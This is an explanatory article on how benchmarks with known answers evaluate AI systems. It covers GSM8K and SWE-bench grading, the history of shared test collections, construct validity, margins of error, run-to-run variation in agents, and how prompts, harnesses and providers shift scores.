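# Validity of benchmarks with known answers for evaluating AI systems

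## What a benchmark with known answers is, and what makes its score valid

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to AI systems to score and compare them. Many benchmarks have correct answers that their makers set before testing any system. Anyone with a copy can then give a new system the same test and grade it the same way, without an expert reading every response. Companies report these scores when they release a model, and researchers cite them as evidence of progress or a lack of it. Each part of the test affects which conclusions a score can support.

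An *item* is one question or task. Its *ground truth* is the correct answer, or the true state of affairs, used to judge whether a system's output is right. The *answer key* holds the ground truth for all the items. The *grader*, which can be a program, another model or a person, scores an output by comparing it with the answer key. The *harness* is the software around the model during the test. It composes the prompt, supplies tools, enforces time limits and, if the model can run code, confines it to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from everything else. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a harness called Inspect, and AISI's *Tutorial* divides a test in nearly the same way, into a dataset, a "solver" that produces an answer for each item, and a "scorer".

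### Two items, from prompt to score

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems. The copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, has 7,473 problems for training models and 1,319 for testing them. In one test problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The task is to work out how many dollars she makes a day. The answer key, which EvalScope's *GSM8K* page reproduces, has a short worked solution (16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, 9 × 2 = 18 dollars) and the target answer, "18".

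The prompt usually contains more than the problem. Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, a version of the test for the Inspect harness, adds an instruction to reason step by step and finish with a line that begins "ANSWER:", and by default it puts ten solved examples before the problem. EvalScope, another harness, supplies four examples and tells the model to put its final answer in a box. The model then writes out its reasoning, and the grader extracts the final number and compares it with the known answer, 18. Under this method, called *exact match*, an item earns 1 if the two numbers agree and 0 if they do not. The benchmark score is the share of items that earned 1.

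The reasoning doesn't affect the score. A model that added the 16 eggs to the 2 dollars would also get 18 and be marked correct. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the correct final answer through flawed reasoning.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests software repair with 2,294 items from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each item pairs an "issue", in which a user reports a bug or requests a feature, with a copy of the project's code from just before a developer dealt with that issue. The model has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The grader runs tests, small programs that exercise the code and check the result, rather than comparing the patch with the developer's own fix. These include the tests the developer wrote alongside the fix, which are not in the prompt.

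The tests used for scoring fall into two groups. *Fail-to-pass* tests failed on the old code and passed after the developer's fix, so they check whether a patch solves the problem. *Pass-to-pass* tests passed before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch has broken something else. The median item has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

One item comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. According to the issue, a Sphinx extension formats the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain configuration setting is on. In the run that Jimenez and colleagues describe, the prompt contained the issue, some instructions, an example of the patch format and the full text of the files that the developer had edited, 1,558 lines in all. Their model, SWE-Llama, edited the right function but made it behave as though the setting were always on.

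To score a patch, the harness restores the project to its old state, installs it, adds the developer's tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. One test generated documentation with the setting switched off and compared it with the expected text. The patch failed this test, so the item scored 0. An item counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks an old feature scores 0, the same as a patch that does nothing.

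The harness also affected these scores. With identical items and tests, Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, resolved 1.96% of the items when a search program chose which files to put in the prompt and 4.8% when the harness supplied the files that the developer had edited. A SWE-bench score therefore measures a model together with its harness, and a comparison of two models means little if the harnesses differed.

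### How an answer comes to be known

Hired contractors wrote the problems and solutions in GSM8K, and different contractors then solved each problem again. Cobbe and colleagues fixed or discarded the problems on which the two answers differed. When they checked a smaller subset again, 1.7% of the problems still produced disagreement, which they take as their estimate of the share with serious errors or ambiguities. A known answer of this kind is an agreement among people who checked each other's work. That agreement is nearly as good as certainty for school arithmetic, but it may not be for harder questions, which fewer people can check.

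Software tests make an answer known without anyone having to specify the right output in full, so many different patches can pass. The benchmark's makers need to be sure that the tests separate a fix from a non-fix, and Jimenez and colleagues checked this by running them. They collected 93,139 pull requests (proposed code changes), of which 11,407 had been accepted, dealt with an issue and changed some tests. They then ran the tests with and without the developer's fix and kept an item only if the fix made at least one failing test pass. They also removed items whose tests called functions that first appear in the fix, because nobody could guess the names. These steps left 2,294 items.

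This method is limited because tests check only the behaviour they exercise. Jimenez and colleagues grant that passing them does not guarantee a good patch, and that models' code is often less thorough, efficient or readable than code written by people. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) reports that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team later issued a revised version, SWE-bench Verified, because some tests were overly specific and some descriptions were vague.

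In mathematics, a proof checker can take the place of the tests. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker, a program, verifies that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The benchmark's makers need only a formal statement of what is to be proved, not an existing proof. Human judgement is needed only to decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

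Finally, the makers of a test can know the answer because they put it there. AISI gives the example of a "capture the flag" exercise, a standard format in computer security. The makers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a sandboxed Linux machine. The model can search the machine using a command line and Python, and the grader checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag. Researchers similarly plant behaviours in models to test whether an audit can detect them.

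Grading can require judgement even when the correct answer is fixed. For example, 2x+3 and 3+2x are equal, but a program that compares characters will mark them as different. For such cases, AISI shows a grader that asks a language model whether the two expressions are equivalent and uses its yes or no to grade the answer. The correct answer doesn't change, but the score now also depends on a second model's judgement.

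### Where the practice comes from

Shared tests with stored answers existed before machine learning became widespread. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, wanted to know which way of indexing articles made them easiest to find. Soboroff's *Shared Data and Community Evaluations* describes the resulting dataset as possibly the first for measuring search. It had 1,400 aerospace engineering abstracts, 225 requests for information (by the count in the retrospective *TREC*), and an answer key listing which documents were relevant to each request.

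In 1991 the US defence research agency DARPA asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build a far larger test collection, which led to the yearly Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). The collection had up to a million documents, too many to judge them all. Judges read only the documents that at least one participating system had ranked near the top, usually in its first 100, and the scoring counted every unread document as irrelevant. Part of the answer key was therefore an assumption, but it was fair enough to the competing systems to allow comparisons between them.

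According to Voorhees (2002), in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, such a collection gives more control than a study with real users, at less cost. For example, the developers of SMART, a search system from Cornell University, kept a frozen copy of the version they had entered in each of the first eight conferences, and later ran every version on every year's collection. The latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest. The yearly results alone could not have established this, because the test changed each year. However, *TREC* describes doing well on the abstract task as "necessary (though not sufficient)" for helping people with their searches.

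Speech recognition took a similar course. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA with the "common task framework", which took shape from the mid-1980s. Researchers had promised machine translation and object recognition within a few years and had not delivered, and according to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, DARPA needed a way to tell whether its money had bought progress. Under the framework, everyone worked on the same narrow problem with the same public data, and their systems were scored on other data that the systems had not seen.

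The division of data into a training set and a test set was not new at that point. What was new, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), was the reuse of such divided datasets as public benchmarks, with the speech collection TIMIT as an influential early case. (There was a forerunner. Bill Highleyman, whose 1959 thesis dealt with handwritten characters, sent his data to other researchers by mail.)

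The reason for keeping test items apart is statistical. Take a model $f$ and $n$ test items, each a question $x_i$ with a known answer $y_i$, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error rate on the test is

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

and the quantity of interest is the expected error $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the rate over all the questions that the same source could supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that suffice for the first to estimate the second. The model must be independent of the test items, which rules out training on them. The items must be independent random draws from one source. And there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions will sometimes do, at the price of wider margins of error.

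If the conditions hold for GSM8K, a model that gets 90% of the test items right would get about 90% right on further problems of the kind those contractors wrote. The statistics don't show whether it could do a shop's accounts.

### Repeatable and wrong

*Repeatability* is how closely the scores agree when someone runs the same test on the same model more than once. A test can be highly repeatable and still be poor, although people sometimes treat repeatability as a general sign of quality.

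The training library XTuner includes a short program that extracts answers from GSM8K solutions. In its strict mode, it accepts only a number that follows four hash marks, the format of the original dataset. In its flexible mode, it takes the last number in the text. If a model works out Janet's income correctly and ends with "She makes 18 dollars a day by selling 9 eggs," both modes mark the item wrong, because the flexible mode extracts 9 and the strict mode finds no answer. Repeating the grading can't expose the fault, because the same code gives the same verdict every time. If the model often writes sentences of this form, averaging over more items only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

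*Validity* concerns what one can justifiably conclude from a score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that even a benchmark free of leaked answers and labelling errors would not be the final goal, because users care about the ability behind the score. In psychology, where the term comes from, a *construct* is something that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or, for a language model, "mathematical reasoning". *Construct validity* is the extent to which a score supports a claim about the ability or behaviour that the test is said to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) traces the formal notion to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who published it in 1955.

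Several narrower kinds of evidence bear on a benchmark's validity. One is *content validity*, which is whether the items represent the whole construct or just the part that is convenient to test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The AIME is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that borrows those questions will contain few large numbers, which language models have struggled with. SWE-bench also has a coverage problem. All its items are in Python, and 850 of the 2,294 come from a single project, the web framework Django.

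*Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts what the system does outside the test. For SWE-bench, one might ask whether project maintainers would accept more patches from a model with a higher score. To find out, researchers have to measure acceptance separately and check whether it correlates with the score. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) classifies predictive validity as a form of criterion validity, which is the agreement of a score with an outside standard.

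Other evidence comes from comparing benchmarks. Two benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should rank models similarly (*convergent* validity), and their rankings should agree less with those from a benchmark of an unrelated ability (*discriminant* validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks, using models' scores on individual items.

Freiesleben and Zezulka prefer to treat validity as a property of the inference drawn from a benchmark rather than of the benchmark itself. They write $M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$, which means that the measurements $M$ on a set of models $F$, together with some assumptions $A$, imply a conclusion $I$. In practice, an evaluator states the conclusion first, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against them, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. On a rival philosophical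 account, validity belongs to the instrument and depends on a causal link between the construct and the measurement. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary. The inference-based account is more useful to someone reading a leaderboard because it explains how a single GSM8K score can be good evidence about school arithmetic and poor evidence about reasoning in general.

### From phenomenon to claim

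Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a chain that starts with a *phenomenon*, their word for the construct. The makers turn the phenomenon into a *task*, score performance on the task with a *metric*, and use the result to support a *claim* about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is exact match.

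Any step in the reasoning from a score to a conclusion about ability can fail. Cobbe and colleagues, who made GSM8K, say that its difficulty lies in reading comprehension as well as logical reasoning, so a low score might reflect weakness in either. It might also reflect slips in arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator to reduce these slips, but the calculator is not part of the benchmark, and running GSM8K without one measures something slightly different. Bean and colleagues propose having the model submit an expression for the grader to evaluate, which would make the calculation part of the scoring.

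*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) divides the first link further, using a distinction from Hanna Wallach and colleagues between a *background concept*, the loose and varied meaning that a word like "reasoning" has in general use, and a *systematised concept*, the explicit definition that the benchmark's makers adopt. Without a systematised concept, nobody can say which items belong in the benchmark.

The largest review of how often benchmark makers attend to these issues is by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, starting in 2018 for some and 2020 for others and ending in 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, cut those to 522. In an earlier trial on 50 articles, the model had matched human labels with an F1 score of 84% (a measure that penalises both wrong inclusions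 and wrong exclusions). Then 29 experts read the remaining articles, kept 445 benchmarks and coded each one against a common list of questions.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. Most benchmarks (81.3%) used exact match as a metric at least in part, and 40.7% used no other metric. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark had construct validity.

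Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks. Random sampling is the textbook justification for using a test score to predict performance on further questions of the same kind, so most of these benchmarks need a different justification for even that modest inference.

The percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Most articles had a single main reviewer. Two reviewers worked on each article in a random sample of 46, and their mean Brennan–Prediger kappa was .524. This statistic is $(p-1/k)/(1-1/k)$, where $p$ is the share of cases in which the reviewers agree and $k$ is the number of possible answers, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, .524 corresponds to agreement in about 76% of cases. It is presumably easy to judge whether an article used exact match and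 much harder to judge whether a definition is "contested", so the 47.8% could plausibly be off by a few points in either direction. The sample also excludes anything published after 2024 and benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

*The Benchmark Trap* cites the review to argue that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack construct validity, or evidence of it. This goes further than the data, because the reviewers coded what articles reported, not whether the benchmarks were valid. A benchmark can measure the right thing even if its paper never argues that it does, and a paper's argument for validity can be wrong. For example, Bean and colleagues note that the GSM8K paper doesn't analyze the models' errors and leaves the link between word problems and logical reasoning unclear, but they still judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics.

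## How repeatable the scores are

When the answer key stays the same, a developer can rerun a benchmark, test two models on identical items, and let outsiders check the published scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of most model developers, shares its test code and publishes the prompt, response and score for each question, so readers can check the items behind a score they doubt.

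Attempts to reproduce reported scores often succeed. Epoch AI compared the scores that developers had reported on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with its own runs and found that most agreed closely. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes how it tested its own set-up by matching the results that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 on a software benchmark.

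Epoch AI's and OpenAI's results on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, did not match. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons: OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, allowed more computation per problem, or run a different selection of problems (180 rather than 290). Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's runs and could not tell which reason was right. A shared answer key lets others rerun a benchmark, but two scores can still differ because of chance or the set-up.

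### How precise one score is

Chance enters first through the choice of items. Suppose a model would get a share $p$ of all questions of some kind right, and the benchmark has $n$ independent questions of that kind. Each item scores 0 or 1 and has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average over $n$ items has a standard error of

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of $p$ about 95% of the time. Evaluators don't know $p$, so they use the observed score instead.

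SWE-bench Verified has 500 items. For a model that resolves 80% of them, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/500}=0.018$, which gives a margin of about 3.5 points either way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a test of 43 problems, two of which are public. Epoch scores models on the other 41, so a score of 88% has a margin of about 10 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

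The formula also fails on small tests when the score is near 100%. For 42 right answers out of 43, it gives an upper limit of 102%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 88% to 99.6%.

These margins apply to claims about further questions of the same kind. For someone who cares only about the 500 items in the benchmark, there is no sampling error, because the score already covers all of them. According to ExecutiveGov, a 2026 publication from NIST calls the score on the fixed items "benchmark accuracy" and the expected score on similar questions "generalized accuracy". NIST estimates the two separately. Leaderboards seldom make clear which one they use to rank systems.

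Items also have to be independent for the formula to work, and in many benchmarks they come in groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to miss several of its questions. Miller's correction adds the products of the deviations within each group:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\neq j}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})},$$

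where $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$ and $\bar{s}$ is the overall average. If questions in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. For an Anthropic model on DROP, it grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. SWE-bench may have the same problem, since more than a third of its items come from Django.

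### Comparing two models item by item

When two models take the same test, the margin of error on each score is a poor guide to the difference between the models. Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 items (80%) and model B solves 415 (83%). An analyst who treats these as separate experiments combines the standard errors as $\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$ and finds that B leads by 3.0 points with a margin of error of 4.8 points, so the lead could easily be luck.

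Now suppose the item-level results are available. Both models solved 385 items, both failed 70, B alone solved 30, and A alone solved 15. The analyst can score each item +1, 0 or −1 according to which model did better, and compute the standard error of those differences. The lead is still 3.0 points, but the margin of error is now 2.6, so chance is a less plausible explanation. Most of the uncertainty in each score came from the chance selection of easy or hard items, which affected both models alike. Without comparing the models item by item, the analyst would have needed about 1,700 items for the same precision.

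How much pairing helps depends on how far the models agree about which items are hard. In a worked example of Miller's, pairing removes a third of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about one-third between the two models' scores. To detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator would then need 969 items. The same calculation without pairing gives about 1,450. Either number is larger than many benchmarks. (Miller states the correlation as 0.5, but that would remove half of the variance and bring the 969 down to about 730.)

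This matters for the top of today's leaderboards. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) ran the models on one shared harness. In September, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4%, a difference of three items out of 500. Even if the two models' results differed only on those three items, two equally good models would produce a gap that large one time in four by chance. Claude Fable 5, in seventh place, was ten items behind the leader. That gap could be statistically significant if the two models failed mostly the same items, but the percentages alone aren't enough to tell whether they did.

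### Running the same model again

A model usually writes its answer by drawing each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities that it computes. It can therefore solve an item in one run and fail it in the next. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s})=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}.$$

Here $x$ is the model's long-run success rate on an item, and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ measures how much that rate varies across items. The second term is the variance from answering each item only once. On a pass-or-fail item with success rate $x_i$, this variance is $x_i(1-x_i)$, which is zero if the model always or never succeeds and largest if it succeeds half the time. Running every item $K$ times and averaging divides the second term by $K$ but doesn't change the first term, which only more items can reduce.

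If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the terms would be 1/12 and 1/6. Two runs would cut the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but adding more could never cut it by more than two-thirds.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much of the error in a score comes from variation between runs and how much from the choice of exercises. They tested 16 models on 99 recent programming exercises from the website LeetCode, with five runs per exercise under each of two prompts. On average, models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the exercises. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the median model's margin of error by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. After counting both sources of error, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on their leaderboard.

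Zhou and colleagues also warn against counting repeated runs as separate exercises when calculating the standard error. Five runs of 99 exercises make 495 results, but using $n=495$ in the formula gives a margin about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new exercises, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those 99 exercises alone. They recommend two or three runs, enough to estimate both kinds of error, and spending the rest of the budget on new items. Reruns could help more in other settings, because their models ran with fairly little randomness and most exercises were either very easy or very hard for a given model.

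#### Agents vary more

The amount of randomness depends on a setting called *temperature*. Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, because the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how it divides up the work and which other requests it processes at the same time. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the software takes.

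An *agent* is a model that works through many steps with tools, so one changed token can alter everything that follows. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures on SWE-bench Verified. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 items, for 60,000 task runs in total. Within a combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At temperature 0, the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 to 1.8 points, and for every model and harness it was at least as high as at the recommended temperature.

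In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model had to make a Django class called Paginator iterable. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check", which led to different first commands. One run looked in only one file and later inserted its code in the wrong place. The other searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

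These results also allow a rough estimate of how much of the variance in an agent's score comes from rerunning it. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in the R2E-Gym harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula for a single score gives a total standard error of 2.1 points, so about half the variance came from rerunning. For Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5% in the other harness, rerunning accounted for about a quarter of the variance, close to what Zhou and colleagues found for short programs.

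Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. These run counts apply to a difference on the same 500 items. A claim about other software tasks is also subject to error from the choice of items, which repeating the runs does not reduce.

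Another problem with setting the temperature to 0 is that it can lower the score by far more than the noise it is supposed to remove. In the simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller also advises against using temperature 0 on theoretical grounds. If a model would answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time, its accuracy on that question becomes 100% at temperature 0, while an accuracy of 40% becomes 0%. This removes the variation between runs but increases the variation between questions, which averaging over runs can't reduce.

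#### One task, hundreds of times

A benchmark averages over many tasks, but a team using an agent often has only one task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in depth. They gave an agent a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late and asked it to improve the program. The grader then tested the new program on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score was the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

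The study included 584 runs in all. In the main experiment, three agents were each run on two models, with 52 runs for each of the six pairings. (Here, as in much of the literature on coding, *agent* means the harness.) Excluding ten runs that broke the task's rules, the average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107. Retraining and rescoring the same program changed the result by only about 0.0002, so the grader wasn't the cause of the variation between runs.

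In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's data, comparing three runs of each pairing put the worse one ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences they observed between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. They chose the widest gaps after seeing the data, so even these numbers may be optimistic. Real differences did show up with enough runs. A larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, about seven standard errors from zero, yet with one run of each, the smaller model still scored higher 28% of the time.

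Some scores are more stable than this. An average can stay almost the same while individual results change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of whether models can operate particle physics software, reports five repeats with ten models. Of 280 combinations of model and task, 49 changed between pass and fail at least once, but the average score had a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, found that almost 90% of its results varied by less than one point over three runs. The largest standard deviation, 4.2 points, came from a test with 100 questions.

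Scores vary more when the grading changes as well. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a tool-use test with 95 tasks. In each run, a language model writes new grading criteria and then applies them. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The formula for the standard error of a single score gives 4.7 points for 95 tasks, so the results varied about as much as if each run had used a fresh set of tasks. A fixed answer key with a fixed grader removes at least this source of variation.

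### At least once, or every time

Two models might both have an average success rate of 50%, even though one always solves the same half of the items and the other has an even chance of solving any item on each try. Evaluators use two measures to distinguish them. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ tries at an item succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed, both averaged over items. With five tries, the first model scores 50% on both measures, while the second has a pass@5 of $1-0.5^5$, or 97%, and a pass^5 of $0.5^5$, or 3%.

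In practice, evaluators make more than $k$ tries at each item and work out what would happen if they picked $k$ of those tries at random. Suppose an item had $s$ successes and $f$ failures. The chance that all $k$ picks are successes, and the chance that all are failures, are

$$A=\binom{s}{k}\Big/\binom{s+f}{k},\qquad B=\binom{f}{k}\Big/\binom{s+f}{k}.$$

The average of $A$ over all items is pass^k, and the average of $1-B$ is pass@k. Suppose a model solved an item in 6 of 10 tries and $k$ is 3. There are 120 ways to pick three of the 10 tries. Four of those contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so for this item $1-B$ is 97% and $A$ is 17%.

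Bjarnason and colleagues found large gaps between pass@5 and pass^5 for real agents. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness solved 34.4% of the items on an average try, but its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 only 15.5%. Devstral-2 was steadier, with 63.5% on an average try, 76.2% for pass@5 and 49.1% for pass^5. The same pattern appears in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, where GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs under somewhat different set-ups. It solved four problems in both runs and eight in at least one.

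The relevant measure depends on what happens to the failures. If a proof checker can pick out the one valid proof among a hundred attempts, pass@100 is the useful number. If an agent handles customers' refunds and nobody reviews its work, pass^k is more useful, although ten tries will probably not reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand. If a developer runs a test five times and publishes the best overall score, that score is neither pass@k nor pass^k.

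### Prompts, harnesses and providers

Running a benchmark more times doesn't remove score differences caused by set-up, and evaluators often set up the same benchmark differently. Epoch AI compared four software libraries that run GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA. Each library used its own prompt, and the default temperature was 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the other. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

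Epoch found that the differences in that range were not statistically significant on 198 questions and that scores varied by a similar amount when the settings stayed the same. It considers the effect of the prompt typically small for current reasoning models on simple question-and-answer tests. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* nevertheless presents the range as an effect of the configuration.

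The harness has a larger effect on agents. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, far more than the run-to-run variation Bjarnason and colleagues measured. One harness might offer a better tool for editing files or more room to recover from errors. Using one simple harness for all models makes the comparison fairer, but it can understate how well a model would perform in the product people use.

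A benchmark score can even depend on the computer running the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks agents carry out at a command line. Anthropic changed only the limits on memory and processing power, keeping the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than under the strictest setting.

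Under strict limits, the system shut down any task that used too much memory, even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks ended in such infrastructure errors. Raising the limits to three times the specification mostly prevented crashes, with no clear change in the success rate. Beyond that point, the test became easier because agents could solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match. The makers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to choose the limits for version 4.0, and report fewer timeouts and errors.

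Epoch found the widest gaps in scores between companies that serve the same open-weight model. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder's account of Epoch's chart of 15 providers. The low scores partly reflect faults in the service rather than the model's ability in science, because Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and some returned empty or truncated responses. A customer would run into these faults too, but an evaluator measuring the model itself has to remove them, as Epoch says it does for the scores on its public site.

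Other faults are harder to notice. When requests came through an intermediary, Amazon's Bedrock service did not receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at "low", "medium" and "high". MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on the customer-service test tau-bench differed by 23 points between its own interface and the common standard one. In *Token Arena* (2026), 19 services running gpt-oss-120B differed by up to 9.5 points on AIME 2025, though chance could account for part of the range because the exam has only 30 problems.

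### What makes a rerun a rerun

Many published scores come without the details needed to repeat them. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is a good example of a full record. It documents the prompt, tools, token limits and computing environment, and includes a dated log of changes. The log is necessary because an upgrade to the harness, environments and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly, and a reader who didn't know about the upgrade could mistake the higher scores for progress in the models.

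For a second run to count as a repeat of the first, the record needs to cover at least these points:

- **Items.** The benchmark's version and any items left out. Epoch uses 484 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified because the others don't run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5.
- **Model.** The exact version, the provider, the interface and the date. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) adds the provider's effective limit on the length of the input, since two services can offer one model under the same name with different limits.
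- **Settings.** The full prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the level of reasoning effort.
- **Harness and machine.** The harness version, its tools, the limits on tokens and time, and the processor and memory limits. Anthropic recommends stating both the memory that a task is sure to get and the point at which the system shuts it down. Versions of the installed software belong here too, because, as Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, point out, test environments drift when outside packages change after a benchmark's release.
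- **Grading.** The grader's code, the name and settings of any model that acts as judge, and the treatment of timeouts, refusals and failed requests.
- **Results.** The number of runs and the result for each item in each run, so that others can compute paired differences and separate the two kinds of error.

Even this record may not be enough for a model that runs on someone else's servers. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions and model names in their experiment, but they could not fix the software behind the hosted models, which a provider can change without notice. An evaluator who has the model's weights can at least keep that software constant.

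## Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

The margins of error in the last section assume that a score of 0 means the model got the item wrong. In 2026, experts rechecked the items in several well-known benchmarks and found that answers marked wrong were often correct. Fixing the errors in the tests raised some scores by a few points and others by more than 50.

### Five kinds of fault

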